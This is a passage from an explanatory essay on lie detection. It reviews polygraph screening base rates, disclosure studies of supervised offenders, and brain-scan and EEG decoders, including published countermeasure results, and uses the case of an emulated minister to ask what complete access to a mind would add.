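| Suspects | 50% | 2,500 | 170 | 2,670 | 2,500 | 4,830 |
| Suspects | 20% | 1,000 | 19 | 1,019 | 4,000 | 4,981 |
| Employees | 80% | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Employees | 50% | 5 | 340 | 345 | 5 | 9,650 |
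| Employees | 20% | 2 | 39 | 41 | 8 | 9,951 |

At the strictest cutoff, 1,606 employees fail, of whom 8 are spies. An employee who fails has about a 0.5 percent chance of being a spy, whereas a suspect who fails the same test has an 83 percent chance of being guilty.

The Council summarises the trade-off with a false positive index, the number of innocent people flagged for each guilty person caught. In the symbols used earlier for positive predictive value, the index is *f*(1 − *b*) / (*sb*). At the strictest cutoff the index is about 200 for the employees and 0.2 for the suspects, a thousandfold difference that comes entirely from the base rate.

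Even at the accuracy its defenders claim, polygraph screening would flag far more innocent employees than spies. Suppose 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, and the test catches 90 percent of spies and flags 10 percent of everyone else. It would catch 9 spies and flag 999 innocent people, so more than 99 percent of those who failed would be innocent.

The real base rate may be far lower than one in a thousand. The Council mentions one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history, though others may have gone undetected. At that rate and with the strictest cutoff, the test in the table would flag about 20,000 innocent people for each spy it found.

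How badly this would affect an inspection of ministers depends on how common the wrongdoing is. If one official in ten takes bribes, the middle cutoff would flag about 500 bribe-takers and 306 honest officials out of 10,000. About 62 percent of the people flagged would be guilty, so the list would be useful to an investigator. Plans to overturn an election are probably much rarer, so an inspector looking for them would be closer to the position of the national laboratories.

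Doctors who screen for rare diseases have a similar problem, but they usually have either a much more accurate first test or a better, more invasive test for people who fail the first. The Council found no such second test for the polygraph. An agency that flags 1,606 employees therefore has to investigate them all or damage the careers of a great many loyal people. The CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases and effectively suspended the officers concerned, some for years, which devastated morale. An emulated official's archived copies might provide a second test, but somebody would still have to examine them.

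### Setting the test so that few people fail

Agencies can avoid most of these problems by choosing a lenient cutoff, and several seem to have done so. The US Defense Department gave 8,784 counterintelligence examinations and reported that 290 people, about 3 percent, showed significant responses or provided substantive information. After the arrest of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, the FBI tested about 700 of its staff. Its director said that fewer than 1 percent had unresolved results still under investigation.

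The Council uses a simple model in which the scores of liars and of truthful people each follow a bell curve of the same width. In that model, a test that flags 3 percent of honest employees catches about a quarter of the spies if *A* is 0.80, and just under half if *A* is 0.90. The Defense Department's failure rate was so low that, if any spies took the test and admitted nothing, most of them probably passed.

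The effective cutoff can differ from the official one. Examiners told the Council that they could influence people's physical reactions, and an examiner who expects to find few liars may be gentler with everyone. Two agencies could therefore use the same scoring rules but have different effective cutoffs. If Keel's friends supplied her inspector, they might not need to change the published standard to help her pass.

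### The spies who passed

Some spies have passed polygraphs while they were spying. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, passed in 1986 and again in 1991. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency who was working for Cuba, passed in 1994. After a Cuban intelligence officer defected in 1987, the CIA learned that many of its supposed agents in Cuba had been working for Havana, some of whom had passed polygraphs.

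These cases show that the test can miss spies at agencies that rely on it, but not how often. To estimate the rate, we would need to know how many other spies failed the test, but the government classifies the polygraph records of known spies.

Hanssen's case is different because nobody gave him a polygraph while he was spying. The Council considered what would have happened if he had taken three tests over fifteen years under the FBI's later rules. It concluded that, even without trying to beat the test, he would probably have escaped detection at least until he had done considerable damage.

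The bell-curve model suggests why. If the test flags 1 percent of honest employees and has an *A* of 0.80, it catches about 13 percent of spies. A spy would pass three such tests about two times in three, or about one time in three if *A* is 0.90. These figures assume that each result is independent of the others, which favors the test. Even if Hanssen had failed, most of the colleagues flagged with him would have been innocent.

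Spies can also practise beating the polygraph. People can consciously alter everything it measures, and some countermeasures have worked in laboratory experiments, although it isn't clear whether an examiner trained to look for them would notice. Honest employees probably won't bother to learn countermeasures, but the people screening is most meant to catch have the best reasons to, and a foreign intelligence service can afford a machine and a coach to train them.

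The Council was especially worried about how agencies treat employees who pass. After meeting with officials at several agencies, including the FBI, its members believed that many of these officials regarded an employee who had passed as cleared of suspicion. In the example of the 10,000 laboratory employees, each has a one in 1,000 chance of being a spy before the test. A pass at the most lenient cutoff lowers that chance only to about one in 1,245 (8 out of 9,959). Nearly all employees who pass are loyal, but that was already true of the whole group before the test. A pass at the strictest cutoff is better evidence, lowering the chance to about one in 4,200, but that cutoff also flags 1,598 innocent people.

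Trusting the test even slightly too much could cancel its benefit. At the most lenient cutoff, the agency catches two spies and misses eight. This example assumes that all ten would have done equal damage and that the two who are caught do none. If the agency then relaxes its other precautions, so that each remaining spy does more than 25 percent extra damage, it would have been better off without the test. The strictest cutoff misses only two spies, so each would have to do more than five times the damage before the agency was worse off. Keel's government would face this risk if a parliamentary committee stopped reading her orders closely because she had passed her inspection in May.

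### Whether the prospect of a test keeps people honest

An agency might reasonably accept all these errors if the test scared spies away. Someone planning to sell secrets might not apply for a job that requires a polygraph, or might take the job and behave, or resign before his next examination. The test could have this effect even if the machine didn't work, and the Council compares it to a fake burglar-alarm sticker in a window.

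The best anecdote in favour of deterrence is about John Walker, a retired US Navy officer who pleaded guilty in 1985 to spying for the Soviet Union. According to an account the Council heard, his handlers told him not to spy until he had reached the highest position that didn't require a polygraph. They told him to then refuse any promotion to a post that did, and to retire if promotion became compulsory.

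If the story is true, the polygraph had some value because it kept Walker out of the most sensitive posts. But it didn't stop him spying, because he and his handlers arranged his career to avoid the test. Inspecting only ministers could likewise shift the planning of a coup to officials one rank below them.

The Council thought polygraph screening probably had some deterrent effect, but it found no direct research on this in any setting, so it had to reason from other kinds of surveillance. Drivers slow down where they expect radar traps, and drug use in the US armed forces fell after the services introduced frequent random testing. Both examples suggest that unpredictable tests deter more than scheduled ones. But urine tests are much harder to dispute than polygraph charts, and much else was presumably changing in the armed forces at the time.

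Deterrence is also hard to combine with a friendly cutoff. The Council notes that a test would lose much of its deterrent effect if everyone knew that nobody failed it, so it helps to keep examinees somewhat unsure of the cutoff. That may be possible with a junior clerk, but an interior minister would probably see the annual figures and could ask her own experts how easy the test is to beat.

Honest people may also stay away, for fear of failing by mistake. In theory, the more accurate people believe the test to be, the more it deters guilty people and the less it deters innocent ones. An agency therefore has a reason to exaggerate the test's accuracy. The Council worried more that the officials in charge would believe the exaggeration than that employees would doubt it.

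### Confessions before the test

Examiners who defend the polygraph often point to confessions. They told the Council about people who had passed background checks and ordinary interviews and then admitted serious crimes in a polygraph examination. Other evidence later confirmed some of these admissions. The Council believed the examiners but doubted that the confessions showed the machine could detect lies.

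A person who expects a polygraph to expose her may confess before anyone turns it on. Psychologists use the term "bogus pipeline" for an interrogation with a fake machine that the subject believes is real. The Council found no evidence that people confess more readily with a working polygraph than with a fake one. Agencies' records tend to mix the effect of this belief with the effect of the machine's readings. The FBI told the Council that it might reject an applicant because he admitted something, revealed something he had left off his application, or seemed to be trying to beat the test, or because of his chart. Only the last reason clearly depends on what the machine recorded.

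The most useful evidence on confessions comes from England. *The evaluation of the mandatory polygraph pilot* (Gannon, Wood and colleagues, 2012) followed convicted sex offenders after their release from prison. In the East and West Midlands, offenders had to take polygraph tests as a condition of release. The researchers compared 332 of them with 303 offenders under ordinary supervision in other regions. About every three months, they telephoned the official supervising each offender and asked whether he had disclosed anything new that changed how he was managed, treated or assessed.

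In the polygraph group, 76.5 percent of offenders made at least one such disclosure, compared with 51.2 percent in the other group. The averages were 2.60 and 1.25 disclosures per offender. The tested offenders had spent longer under supervision, 343 days compared with 272, but a large difference in disclosures remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The supervising officials rated the disclosures as about equally serious in both groups, so the extra ones don't seem to have been trivial.

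Most of the extra disclosures came in the polygraph sessions, mainly before the test. Offenders made an average of 0.96 disclosures in the interview beforehand, 0.21 during the test and 0.31 in the meeting afterwards. In ordinary supervision meetings, the two groups disclosed about the same amount. This is roughly what we would expect if offenders disclosed more because they believed in the machine. It doesn't prove that a non-working machine would have been as effective, since the study didn't include one.

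The law did not let officials send an offender back to prison merely for failing a test, but they could do so if he admitted breaking the conditions of his release. An offender who understood this and thought the machine was useless would have done best to say nothing. An emulated minister with good lawyers would presumably soon work out an equivalent strategy.

The questions also affected what people disclosed. Most tests asked about compliance with the conditions of release, and the tested group made 131 disclosures about sexual behaviour, against 22 in the comparison group. But the tested group made 23 disclosures about their past, such as admitting an offence nobody knew about, while the smaller comparison group made 43. Testers who ask mainly about the last few months may learn less about earlier events. Keel's inspector may likewise miss what happened in the previous election if he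 spends the hour asking about the next one.

The design leaves room for doubt because the study was not randomised, although the groups were similar in age, offence and previous sexual offences. The supervising officials knew which group they were in, and those in the pilot may have felt they should have something to report. In an earlier British pilot, the odds of a relevant disclosure were fourteen times greater with the polygraph, but that pilot used volunteers and lacked disclosure forms for about half of the tested offenders.

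The evaluation also suggests that offenders engaged better with supervision as they gained experience of testing, because fewer of them failed. On the first test 95 of 332 offenders failed (29 percent), and on the second 36 of 198 (18 percent). On the third test 19 failed, which the evaluation gives as 9.6 percent. But its other figures imply that 84 offenders were due to take that test, which would make the rate 23 percent, higher than on the second. Even a steady fall could mean that offenders were behaving better, had grown calmer or had learned how to pass.

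### Disclosures and reoffending

The pilot evaluation put the cost of each additional disclosure at £556, and officials in the polygraph group were more likely to act on a disclosure by increasing supervision, warning the offender or telling another agency. That is a benefit if it prevents crimes, but the evaluation wasn't designed to measure reoffending. Compulsory testing spread across the Probation Service in 2014 based on evidence about disclosures. The Ministry of Justice (2025) published an assessment of plans to extend testing to some people convicted of murder.

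Elvin, Little and colleagues (2021), in *Why polygraph testing does not consistently lead to reduced recidivism*, found nine studies that examined reoffending, all from North America. They conclude that the research has not shown that polygraphs significantly affect sexual reoffending, and offers only weak evidence of a moderate reduction in other violent crime.

The most dramatic result, from a 1986 study, is one of the least convincing. The study reported that 31 percent of people on probation with polygraph tests reoffended within two years, compared with 74 percent on ordinary probation. But only 35 people took the tests, which they had agreed to in order to avoid prison, and only five of them had committed sexual offences. Another study reported that 95 percent of 173 tested offenders didn't reoffend within nine years, but it had no comparison group, and sexual reoffending is less common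 than most people assume.

Offenders' accounts of the polygraph's effect are mixed. Some in the Midlands pilot said it helped them manage their behaviour, while people convicted of sexual offences in a larger British evaluation from 2020 said it had little effect. A review of psychological treatment for sexual offending found smaller benefits from programmes that used polygraphs than from those that didn't. Elvin and colleagues suggest that testing may damage the trust between an offender and the person treating him, or that staff may collect disclosures without doing much with them. Someone who beats the test once may also decide that he can safely offend again.

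Reoffending figures are hard to interpret even in a good study. If polygraphs deter some offenders and expose others who would have gone unnoticed, recorded offences could rise while actual offences fall. Similarly, a country that began inspecting its ministers might see more scandals in the first few years because it was finding abuses that had always been there.

A randomised trial would deal with some of the other problems, such as testing people who were already less likely to reoffend. In July 2021 the Ministry of Justice began a three-year pilot of polygraphs for high-risk domestic abuse offenders released from prison. A minister called it a randomised trial in an answer published by Parallel Parliament. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing is evaluating a trial of this kind, which an undated page from the centre describes as ongoing. Such a trial could show whether adding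 polygraph tests to supervision changes offenders' behaviour. To find out whether the machine itself matters, the researchers would also need a group who sat through the same interview wired to a machine that was switched off.

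## Laboratory tests of brain-based lie detection

A polygraph examiner records bodily responses and infers from them what is happening in the mind. Brain scans seem to offer more direct evidence. In 2006 two American companies, Cephos and No Lie MRI, began selling lie detection by brain scan, and No Lie MRI suggested using it to increase public trust in political leaders. Courts in three American cases have since refused to admit such scans as evidence. Farah, Hutchinson and colleagues (2014), in *fMRI Lie Detection*, reviewed the research and called its shortcomings enormous, although they opposed a general ban.

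These scans record far less than a readout of an emulated official would. But the experiments show what happens when researchers try to judge from brain activity whether somebody is lying, as Marta Keel's inspector would also have to do.

### Comparing lies with truths

Most of the research uses functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI. A scanner takes a picture of the volunteer's whole brain about every two seconds. The picture shows changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, typically three or four millimetres across. More active neurons draw in more oxygenated blood, so a stronger signal suggests more activity in that part of the brain. The signal lags several seconds behind the thought, and each voxel contains a huge number of neurons.

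A brain region can be active for many reasons, so researchers compare activity when a volunteer lies with activity when the volunteer tells the truth. In a typical experiment, the volunteer receives two playing cards and is told to admit having one and deny having the other. Both cards then appear on a screen many times, mixed in with cards the volunteer never had. The researchers subtract the average activity during truthful answers from the average during lies and treat the difference as the mark of lying.

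In *Detecting Deception Using Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Kozel, Johnson and colleagues (2005) made the task a little more like a crime. Volunteers pretended to steal either a ring or a watch and then denied taking either one, so one denial was false and the other true. Certain brain regions were reproducibly active during the false denials.

Farah and colleagues combined 28 comparisons of this kind from 23 studies. Several areas, mostly towards the front and sides of the brain, were active during lies more often than chance would explain. But no area was active in all or nearly all of the studies. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (2012) had already noted that laboratories using similar procedures failed to fully replicate each other's findings.

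Most fMRI studies report only averages for a group of volunteers, but the electoral commission wants to know about one individual, Keel. Even a perfectly consistent average wouldn't be enough for an inspector. Men are taller than women on average, for example, but a person's height is a poor guide to their sex.

### Verdicts on one person

*Telling the truth from lie in individual subjects with fast event-related fMRI* (Langleben, Loughead et al., 2005) was the first study to measure how often fMRI could correctly classify a single answer as truth or lie. The researchers gave each of 26 male students an envelope containing the five of clubs, the seven of spades and $20. Each student had to admit having one card and deny having the other. He believed he would lose the money if he failed to hide the card he denied, though in fact every student kept it. The researchers built a decoder from the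 scans of 22 students, and it classified 78 percent of their answers correctly. On the other four students, it classified 76.5 percent of answers correctly, detecting 69 percent of lies and mislabeling 16 percent of truthful answers as lies.

About half the answers in this test were lies, which is unlikely in a real interview. If Keel gave a hundred answers and five were lies, a decoder with the same error rates would flag three or four of the lies and about fifteen of the true answers, so more than four in five flagged answers would be true.

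The design also had a flaw. Each student pressed "yes" for the card he admitted having, which appeared 24 times, and "no" for everything else, which appeared 216 times. Every lie was therefore compared with a truth that used a much rarer button press. Farah and colleagues warn that the decoder may have detected this difference. A later analysis of the same scans reached 88 percent accuracy but had the same problem.

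The students also took longer to tell the truth than to lie, and several brain regions were more active when they told the truth. No region was more active when they lied, at the usual statistical threshold. Langleben and colleagues took these results as evidence against their earlier idea that truth is the brain's default response.

In other studies, researchers pooled many answers from each person before deciding whether he had lied, and reported accuracies from 69 to 100 percent. Kozel's later work shows why the 100 percent figure needs explaining.

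In *Functional MRI Detection of Deception After Committing a Mock Sabotage Crime* (2009), Kozel, Johnson and colleagues randomly assigned healthy adults to commit a pretend crime or not. The saboteurs damaged and stole compact discs that held incriminating video footage. All participants then denied any sabotage while in the scanner. The test correctly identified every saboteur (100 percent sensitivity), but it also flagged 67 percent of the innocent participants (33 percent specificity).

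Kozel and colleagues concluded that the test could help to clear suspects but not to convict them. In the earlier example of a hundred officials, ten of them guilty, a scanner with these error rates would flag all ten guilty officials and about sixty innocent ones. Only 14 percent of those flagged would be guilty, but all thirty who passed would be innocent.

That would make a pass very valuable if the sensitivity held for people in general. But Farah and colleagues point out that the volunteers came from an earlier mock crime, from which the researchers kept only the 25 of 36 participants whose lies the scanner had caught. If the scanner would have missed the other eleven again, its sensitivity for people in general would be about 69 percent, barely above its false positive rate. About 9 percent of the officials who passed would then be guilty, compared with 10 percent of all those scanned.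 This assumes that the scanner would flag innocent people equally often in both groups, which the study didn't test.

Langleben and colleagues recommended nearly the opposite use. Their decoder wrongly flagged fewer truths as lies but missed more lies, so they thought fMRI might work better for confirming a suspicion than for screening. An inspector would have good reason to wonder whether either paper's error rate would hold in his own office.

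### What the scanner may be detecting

Suppose Keel is still human and an examiner shows her the names of the three districts from the police order. She denies recognising them, and part of her brain becomes more active. She may be lying, or she may just have noticed something important.

Two experiments tested whether the brain activity attributed to lying could occur without it. In one, three volunteers each chose a number and later saw it among other numbers in the scanner. The supposed lying regions were more active for the chosen number when the volunteers lied about it, but also when they only looked at the numbers without answering. In the other, volunteers memorised a banknote and a playing card. When they later saw these items, areas identified in studies of lying became more active, although nobody had lied. Farah and colleagues concluded that memory and attention could explain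 many of the published results.

Lying also usually takes effort, since a liar must keep two versions of events in mind and hold back the true one. The brain regions that studies associate with lying also help people concentrate, remember and stop themselves from acting. A truthful answer that takes as much effort could therefore look like a lie. If an inspector asks Keel exactly what she told the police chief in March, answering honestly might take her more effort than falsely saying "I don't recall."

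*Distinguishing deception from its confounds* (Lee, Niu and colleagues, 2024) is the best recent test of this problem. Thirty-three people played a game for money and decided for themselves whether to lie. In each round, one option paid the player more and the other paid a partner more, for example $10 for the player and $7 for the partner, or the reverse. The partner chose between the options but couldn't see the amounts. Before the choice, the player sent a true or false message about which option would earn the partner more. Players sent the false message, which favored themselves, about 55 percent of the time.

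The researchers trained a decoder on 32 players and tested it on the one they had left out, repeating this for every player. When they gave it two averaged scans, one of the player's lies and one of the player's truths, it told them apart for 26 of the 33 players, or 79 percent. But to make those averages, somebody first has to know which answers were lies. On single choices, *A* was only 0.57. (*A* is the measure of accuracy from the polygraph research, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

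Lee and colleagues then applied the same decoder to a second game with the same payoffs, in which the messages said only "I prefer that you choose option A" or B. Players could not lie in this game but could still be selfish. The decoder separated selfish choices from generous ones almost as well as it had separated lies from truths, scoring 70 percent for averaged scans and 0.55 for single choices. Apparently, much of what it had learned to detect was selfishness, or something that goes with it.

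The researchers then adjusted the decoder so that it could no longer distinguish selfish choices from generous ones in the second game. It still detected lies slightly better than chance, with an *A* of 0.56, and could tell lies from honest selfishness with an *A* of 0.53. This suggests that the scans contain some signal specific to lying, but an *A* of 0.53 is nearly useless to an inspector. With the unadjusted decoder, Keel might fail because she wants her party to win, a desire she has never hidden.

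The adjustment also removed only the confusion the researchers had thought to test for. Other games could have tested for fear, shame or the effort of remembering, and each might have revealed another problem. An inspector examining Keel's brain would need to know in advance what else it might be doing when she lied.

### Lies told to order

In most of these experiments, the researchers tell people when to lie. *fMRI and Lie Detection*, a short guide for lawyers, asks whether a volunteer who follows such instructions is lying at all. He deceives nobody, because the person he is "lying" to wrote the instructions. A 2021 meta-analysis, *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions*, still lists this among the field's main problems, along with cooperative volunteers, low stakes and simple comparisons that may not hold outside the laboratory. Lee's players could choose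 whether to lie, but they risked only a few dollars and got no feedback on whether the partner had believed them.

Researchers disagree about how higher stakes would change the results. Langleben and colleagues expected riskier, more realistic lies to produce larger effects and so be easier to detect. Farah and colleagues thought emotion could cause errors in both directions. Answering truthfully about something painful takes self-control, so it may look like lying. Emotion also changes activity in the memory and self-control systems that these tests rely on, so a decoder trained on lies told without emotion may miss one told in fear.

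Practice probably makes lies harder to detect. In an early fMRI study, memorised lies produced less activity than unpractised ones in every lie-related region except one that may be involved in retrieving memories. In a separate experiment, people answered more slowly when they lied, but the difference disappeared after training. Politicians get a lot of practice at giving the same answer. By the time an inspector asks Keel about the election, she may have answered the question at thirty press conferences, and the false answer could come more easily than the true one.

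The volunteers also differ from the people an inspector would most want to catch. Most were healthy young adults, often students. When researchers scanned criminal offenders with antisocial personality disorder, which is related to psychopathy, many did not show the usual activity in the front of the brain while lying on instruction. There is no reason to think most ministers have this disorder, but if unscrupulous officials find lying less of a strain, a test that measures strain would tend to pass them and flag anxious officials.

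A person's beliefs about the test can also matter. In *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, Sip, Carmel and colleagues (2013) had volunteers lie about a mock theft and found that their brain activity during lies depended on whether they thought a lie detector was on. A decoder trained on people who felt safe might therefore work differently on an official who knows the result could end her career.

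The experimenter's biggest advantage over an inspector is that he knows which answers are lies. He dealt the cards, so he can label every answer and use the labels to train the decoder and count its mistakes. An inspector has no such labels for the questions that matter. He could have Keel lie about playing cards for an hour and train a decoder on that, but he would then have to assume that she lies about elections in the same way.

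### Looking for a memory

A concealed information test avoids some of these difficulties. *The role of conflict processing mechanism in deception responses* (2022) notes that the test detects a memory of the crime rather than deception itself, so the examiner doesn't need to know what lying looks like in the brain.

Many such tests use electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. EEG shows only roughly where activity comes from, but it can follow changes over milliseconds. When a rare and meaningful item appears among others, the voltage briefly rises, usually after about 300 milliseconds or somewhat longer, in a response called the P300. One response is too noisy to judge, so the examiner presents each item many times and averages the responses.

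To test Keel, the examiner might show her the date of the police order among five other dates. If the true date consistently produces a larger P300 than the others, she probably recognises it as special. She has to pay attention, and the examiner has to choose the other dates carefully, because one of them could be her daughter's birthday.

Only Japan systematically uses concealed information tests in criminal investigations, and its examiners record bodily responses of the kind a polygraph measures. Brain-based versions of the test are still used mostly in the laboratory.

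Researchers can also use fMRI to look for the pattern of a memory across many voxels. *Evidence of memory from brain data* (2020) explains that memories are spread across networks in the brain, so decoding patterns across a whole network can reveal more than comparing how active each region is. Chadwick, Hassabis and colleagues (2010), in *Decoding Individual Episodic Memory Traces in the Human Hippocampus*, showed that patterns in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, could reveal which of several episodes a person was recalling. To use this method on Keel, an examiner would first need scans of her recalling each episode, so it would be hard to discover a memory she had never admitted to having.

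In 2010, Jesse Rissman and colleagues tested a decoder on a more general task, telling whether a person recognised a face. *Goal-Directed Modulation of Neural Memory Patterns* (Uncapher, Boyd-Meredith and colleagues, 2015) reports that studies like this one reached accuracies of up to 70 to 90 percent. But when the volunteers had to judge something other than whether they had seen the face before, accuracy fell almost to chance. The decoder seems to have worked mainly while people were trying to remember.

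Uncapher, Rissman and colleagues repeated the basic test with 24 men, who each studied 200 faces twice. About a day later, each man viewed 100 of those faces in the scanner, mixed with 100 new ones, and reported honestly which he recognised. Using only the faces the men had judged correctly, the decoder distinguished familiar from new with an *A* of 0.67. Its accuracy was 63 percent overall and 73 percent for the tenth of faces it classified with the highest confidence.

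These are decent results for one look at one face, and an examiner could improve on them by showing several items from the same event. But the decoder learned to recognise the experience of remembering, which people can also have about things that never happened. The men said they had seen 27 percent of the new faces before. An aide who sincerely but wrongly remembers seeing the order might produce much the same result as one who really saw it.

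In *EEG decoders track memory dynamics* (Li, Pazdera and Kahana, 2024), volunteers learned lists of words and later said aloud the ones they could remember. A decoder used EEG recorded just before they said each word to predict, better than chance, whether the word had really been on the list. The study had 98 participants, each of whom attended 24 sessions and studied 576 lists, which would be a lot to ask of an official, even a willing one.

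### How far accuracy falls when people resist

All the accuracy figures so far come from people who were trying to follow instructions, even when told to lie. In several experiments, researchers taught the same people a countermeasure and tested them again.

Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2010), in *Lying in the Scanner*, used fMRI for a concealed information test in which volunteers hid their own dates of birth. The test classified every participant correctly when they used no countermeasures, but its accuracy fell to 33 percent when they did.

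Hsu, Begliomini and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of mental countermeasures on neuroimaging-based concealed information tests*, point out that this countermeasure would have left traces in the scan, so an alert examiner might have noticed it. They tried a purely mental countermeasure with twenty students, who each hid a number between 3 and 8. They trained decoders on students who hid the number without the countermeasure, then tested the decoders on students who used it. The results below cover three ways of analysing these scans, as well as the findings of Ganis and Uncapher.

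| Study | What the researchers measured | Without countermeasures | With countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganis and colleagues | Accuracy for individual participants | 100% | 33% |
| Hsu and colleagues, average activity in seven regions | Sensitivity at a 20% false positive rate | 80% | 61% |
| Hsu and colleagues, detailed patterns in those regions | Sensitivity at a 20% false positive rate | 75% | 37% |
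| Hsu and colleagues, whole brain | Sensitivity at a 20% false positive rate | 65% | 42% |
| Uncapher and colleagues | *A* for single faces | 0.67 | 0.51 |

Hsu and colleagues suggest that whole-brain analysis may be more robust, because its *A* fell only from 0.79 to 0.73, which was not a statistically significant drop. But twenty students are too few to rule out a real drop, and at a false positive rate of 20 percent the whole-brain decoder still missed more than half of those using countermeasures. When the researchers trained a whole-brain decoder on people using the countermeasure, *A* was 0.79, close to the 0.80 they got without countermeasures. An inspector who knew which countermeasure Keel was using might therefore recover most of the lost accuracy.

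In the second half of Uncapher's experiment, the men tried to hide which faces they recognised. They learned how only once they were in the scanner, so they had almost no time to practise. Even so, the decoder's accuracy fell to chance. Even its highest-confidence answers were right only 52 percent of the time.

The scans still contained traces of the memories. Four to six seconds after a face appeared, the decoder did slightly better than chance, with an *A* of 0.55, and it tended to do better with men who had stronger memories. The men had to recognise a face before they could hide that they had. A few seconds later, a decoder trained on those early signals did slightly worse than chance, with an *A* of 0.43, and tended to mistake familiar faces for new ones and new faces for familiar ones. A faster and more detailed recording might catch more in those first few seconds, which is one reason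 to ask what complete access to an emulation would add.

Uncapher and colleagues also trained a decoder on the hidden memories, and it did better than the original decoder had done on honest answers. The men's brain activity therefore still differed between familiar and new faces, but in a way that the first decoder could not detect. To train the second decoder, however, the researchers had to know which faces each man was hiding, and someone who wants to keep a secret is unlikely to provide a few hundred labelled examples.

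EEG tests have similar weaknesses. Bergström, Anderson and colleagues found in *Intentional retrieval suppression can conceal guilty knowledge in ERP memory detection tests* (2013) that people could deliberately suppress the brain activity these tests look for, which significantly reduced the detection of guilt. They concluded that the tests are based on a false assumption that people can't control these signals.

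Researchers have responded by designing tests that are harder to beat. *The effect of mental countermeasures* (2022) describes the complex trial protocol, a version of the P300 test that has resisted several countermeasures that work against the standard version. In *Countering Countermeasures* (2014), Bowman, Filetti and colleagues present names so quickly that most never reach awareness. A person's own name tends to reach awareness anyway, and the speed leaves little time to use a countermeasure. This is promising for checking whether somebody is using a false identity, but it is much less clear whether the date of a police order would reach awareness as reliably as one's own name.

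Both designs addressed countermeasures that researchers already knew about. A government that used either design on its ministers would give them a reason to pay for new countermeasures.

### Decoding words and thoughts

An inspector might prefer to read Keel's thoughts directly, without a list of questions. Decoders can now recover some language from brain activity, but their success depends heavily on the person's cooperation.

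In 2023, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin built a decoder that used fMRI recordings to produce continuous text roughly matching the meaning of stories people were hearing or silently telling themselves. It often got the wording wrong. Each volunteer had to spend many hours in the scanner first, and a decoder trained on one person worked poorly on another. Volunteers could also deliberately prevent it from working. The same laboratory has since found a way to adapt a decoder to a new person with much less training, but that person must still lie motionless and pay attention.

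Implanted electrodes can pick up inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves. In 2025 a team led from Stanford University decoded imagined sentences from people with severe paralysis, who had agreed to brain surgery and helped to train the system. The decoder could also pick up some silent counting that participants had not been asked to communicate. The researchers therefore tested a safeguard that keeps the decoder off until the user thinks of a particular phrase. This protects users only as long as they, and not an inspector, control the software.

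Researchers at Meta, also in 2025, reconstructed sentences from brain activity recorded without surgery while volunteers typed them. They got much better results from magnetic recordings, which require a large machine in a shielded room, than from EEG. The decoder seems to have relied partly on signals for moving the fingers. This task is very different from decoding a sentence that someone has decided to keep to herself.

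Recordings from single neurons can also reveal something about what a person is remembering. Ding, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Reading specific memories from human neurons before and after sleep*, used electrodes deep in the brain to record people watching a video once. A decoder trained on those recordings could later predict when the same person was recalling particular people or places from the video. Each participant needed a separate decoder, but one viewing supplied enough training data, far less than Li's 24 sessions. The researchers knew exactly what had been on the screen, whereas Keel's inspector would need to know what Keel had seen in March and to have recorded her neural activity at the time.

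Even if all these decoders worked perfectly, an inspector could still misunderstand what he read. If Keel silently said "impound the boxes," the decoder would produce those three words whether she was planning to do it or worrying that a colleague would.

### Intentions and dispositions

Some experiments have looked at intentions, but only at what a person intends by the statement she is making at that moment. In *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions* (2015), players were free to lie, and sometimes told the truth because they expected the other player not to believe them. Brain activity could reveal that they meant to deceive even when what they said was true. This would be useful for catching a minister who tries to divert attention from her deputy by truthfully saying that she has signed no order.

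*Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain*, an essay for lawyers about an fMRI experiment, reports strong evidence that knowing something and recklessly taking a chance on it are different brain states. Courts punish the two differently, so the result could matter if Keel broke the law and claimed she hadn't realised. Again, the scan has to take place while the person is in that state, and no human minister will have been in a scanner when she approved the order.

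Neither experiment tested whether a scan could find a plan that someone had made days earlier and would carry out weeks later. To find out, researchers could let volunteers secretly decide whether to break a promise the following month, scan them, and wait to see who broke it. They would also need volunteers who had thought hard about breaking the promise and decided against it, since an interior minister has to think about disputed elections and a scan would have to distinguish such thinking from a plan. Without such a study, we have no error rates for the question the inspector asked Keel.

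There is only a hint that brain scans can reveal a person's disposition. Farah and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could win money by cheating. Those who tended to cheat showed more activity in regions associated with self-control, both when they cheated and when they behaved honestly, while those who tended to be honest didn't show this pattern. Perhaps the cheats had to work at resisting temptation and the honest people hardly felt it. If so, a scan might show something about a person's character even while she is behaving well.

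But this was a difference between groups, in a single situation, over small sums of money. The researchers knew who the cheats were because they had watched them cheat. A useful test of disposition would have to predict how people who had so far behaved well would act under a temptation they had never faced. Also, an official who struggles with temptation but always resists it may be safe to leave in charge of an election.

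## What complete access to a mind would add

The computer that runs an emulated Marta Keel holds the current value of every model neuron and synapse, so an inspector could save those values to a file while she talks, without using a scanner. That would remove most of the practical problems with brain scans and polygraphs, but he would still have to work out what the values mean.

### Which problems would go away

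Complete access would first eliminate noise and low resolution. The emulation's file would contain an exact number for each cell at each step of the program. Head movements, which spoil brain scans, would not be a problem because an emulation is read without a scanner. If Keel secretly tensed a muscle in her virtual body to confuse the test, the file would include the command that tensed it.

Faster recording would help too. Uncapher's scans picked up only a slight trace of a memory before the men hid it, but a record of every millisecond would cover the moment when Keel recognised the three districts. The record could also start long before the interview, because a ministry could record an emulated minister all day.

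A person can also take a test for the first time only once, but the inspector could restore Keel from last night's saved copy and test her again, with different wording or a different examiner, and she would not remember the first attempt.

Other problems would remain. Plots to overturn elections would presumably be just as rare among emulated ministers, and Keel could still use mental countermeasures. The file would also leave out anything about the original woman that the emulation failed to capture.

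### Running a brain that nobody understands

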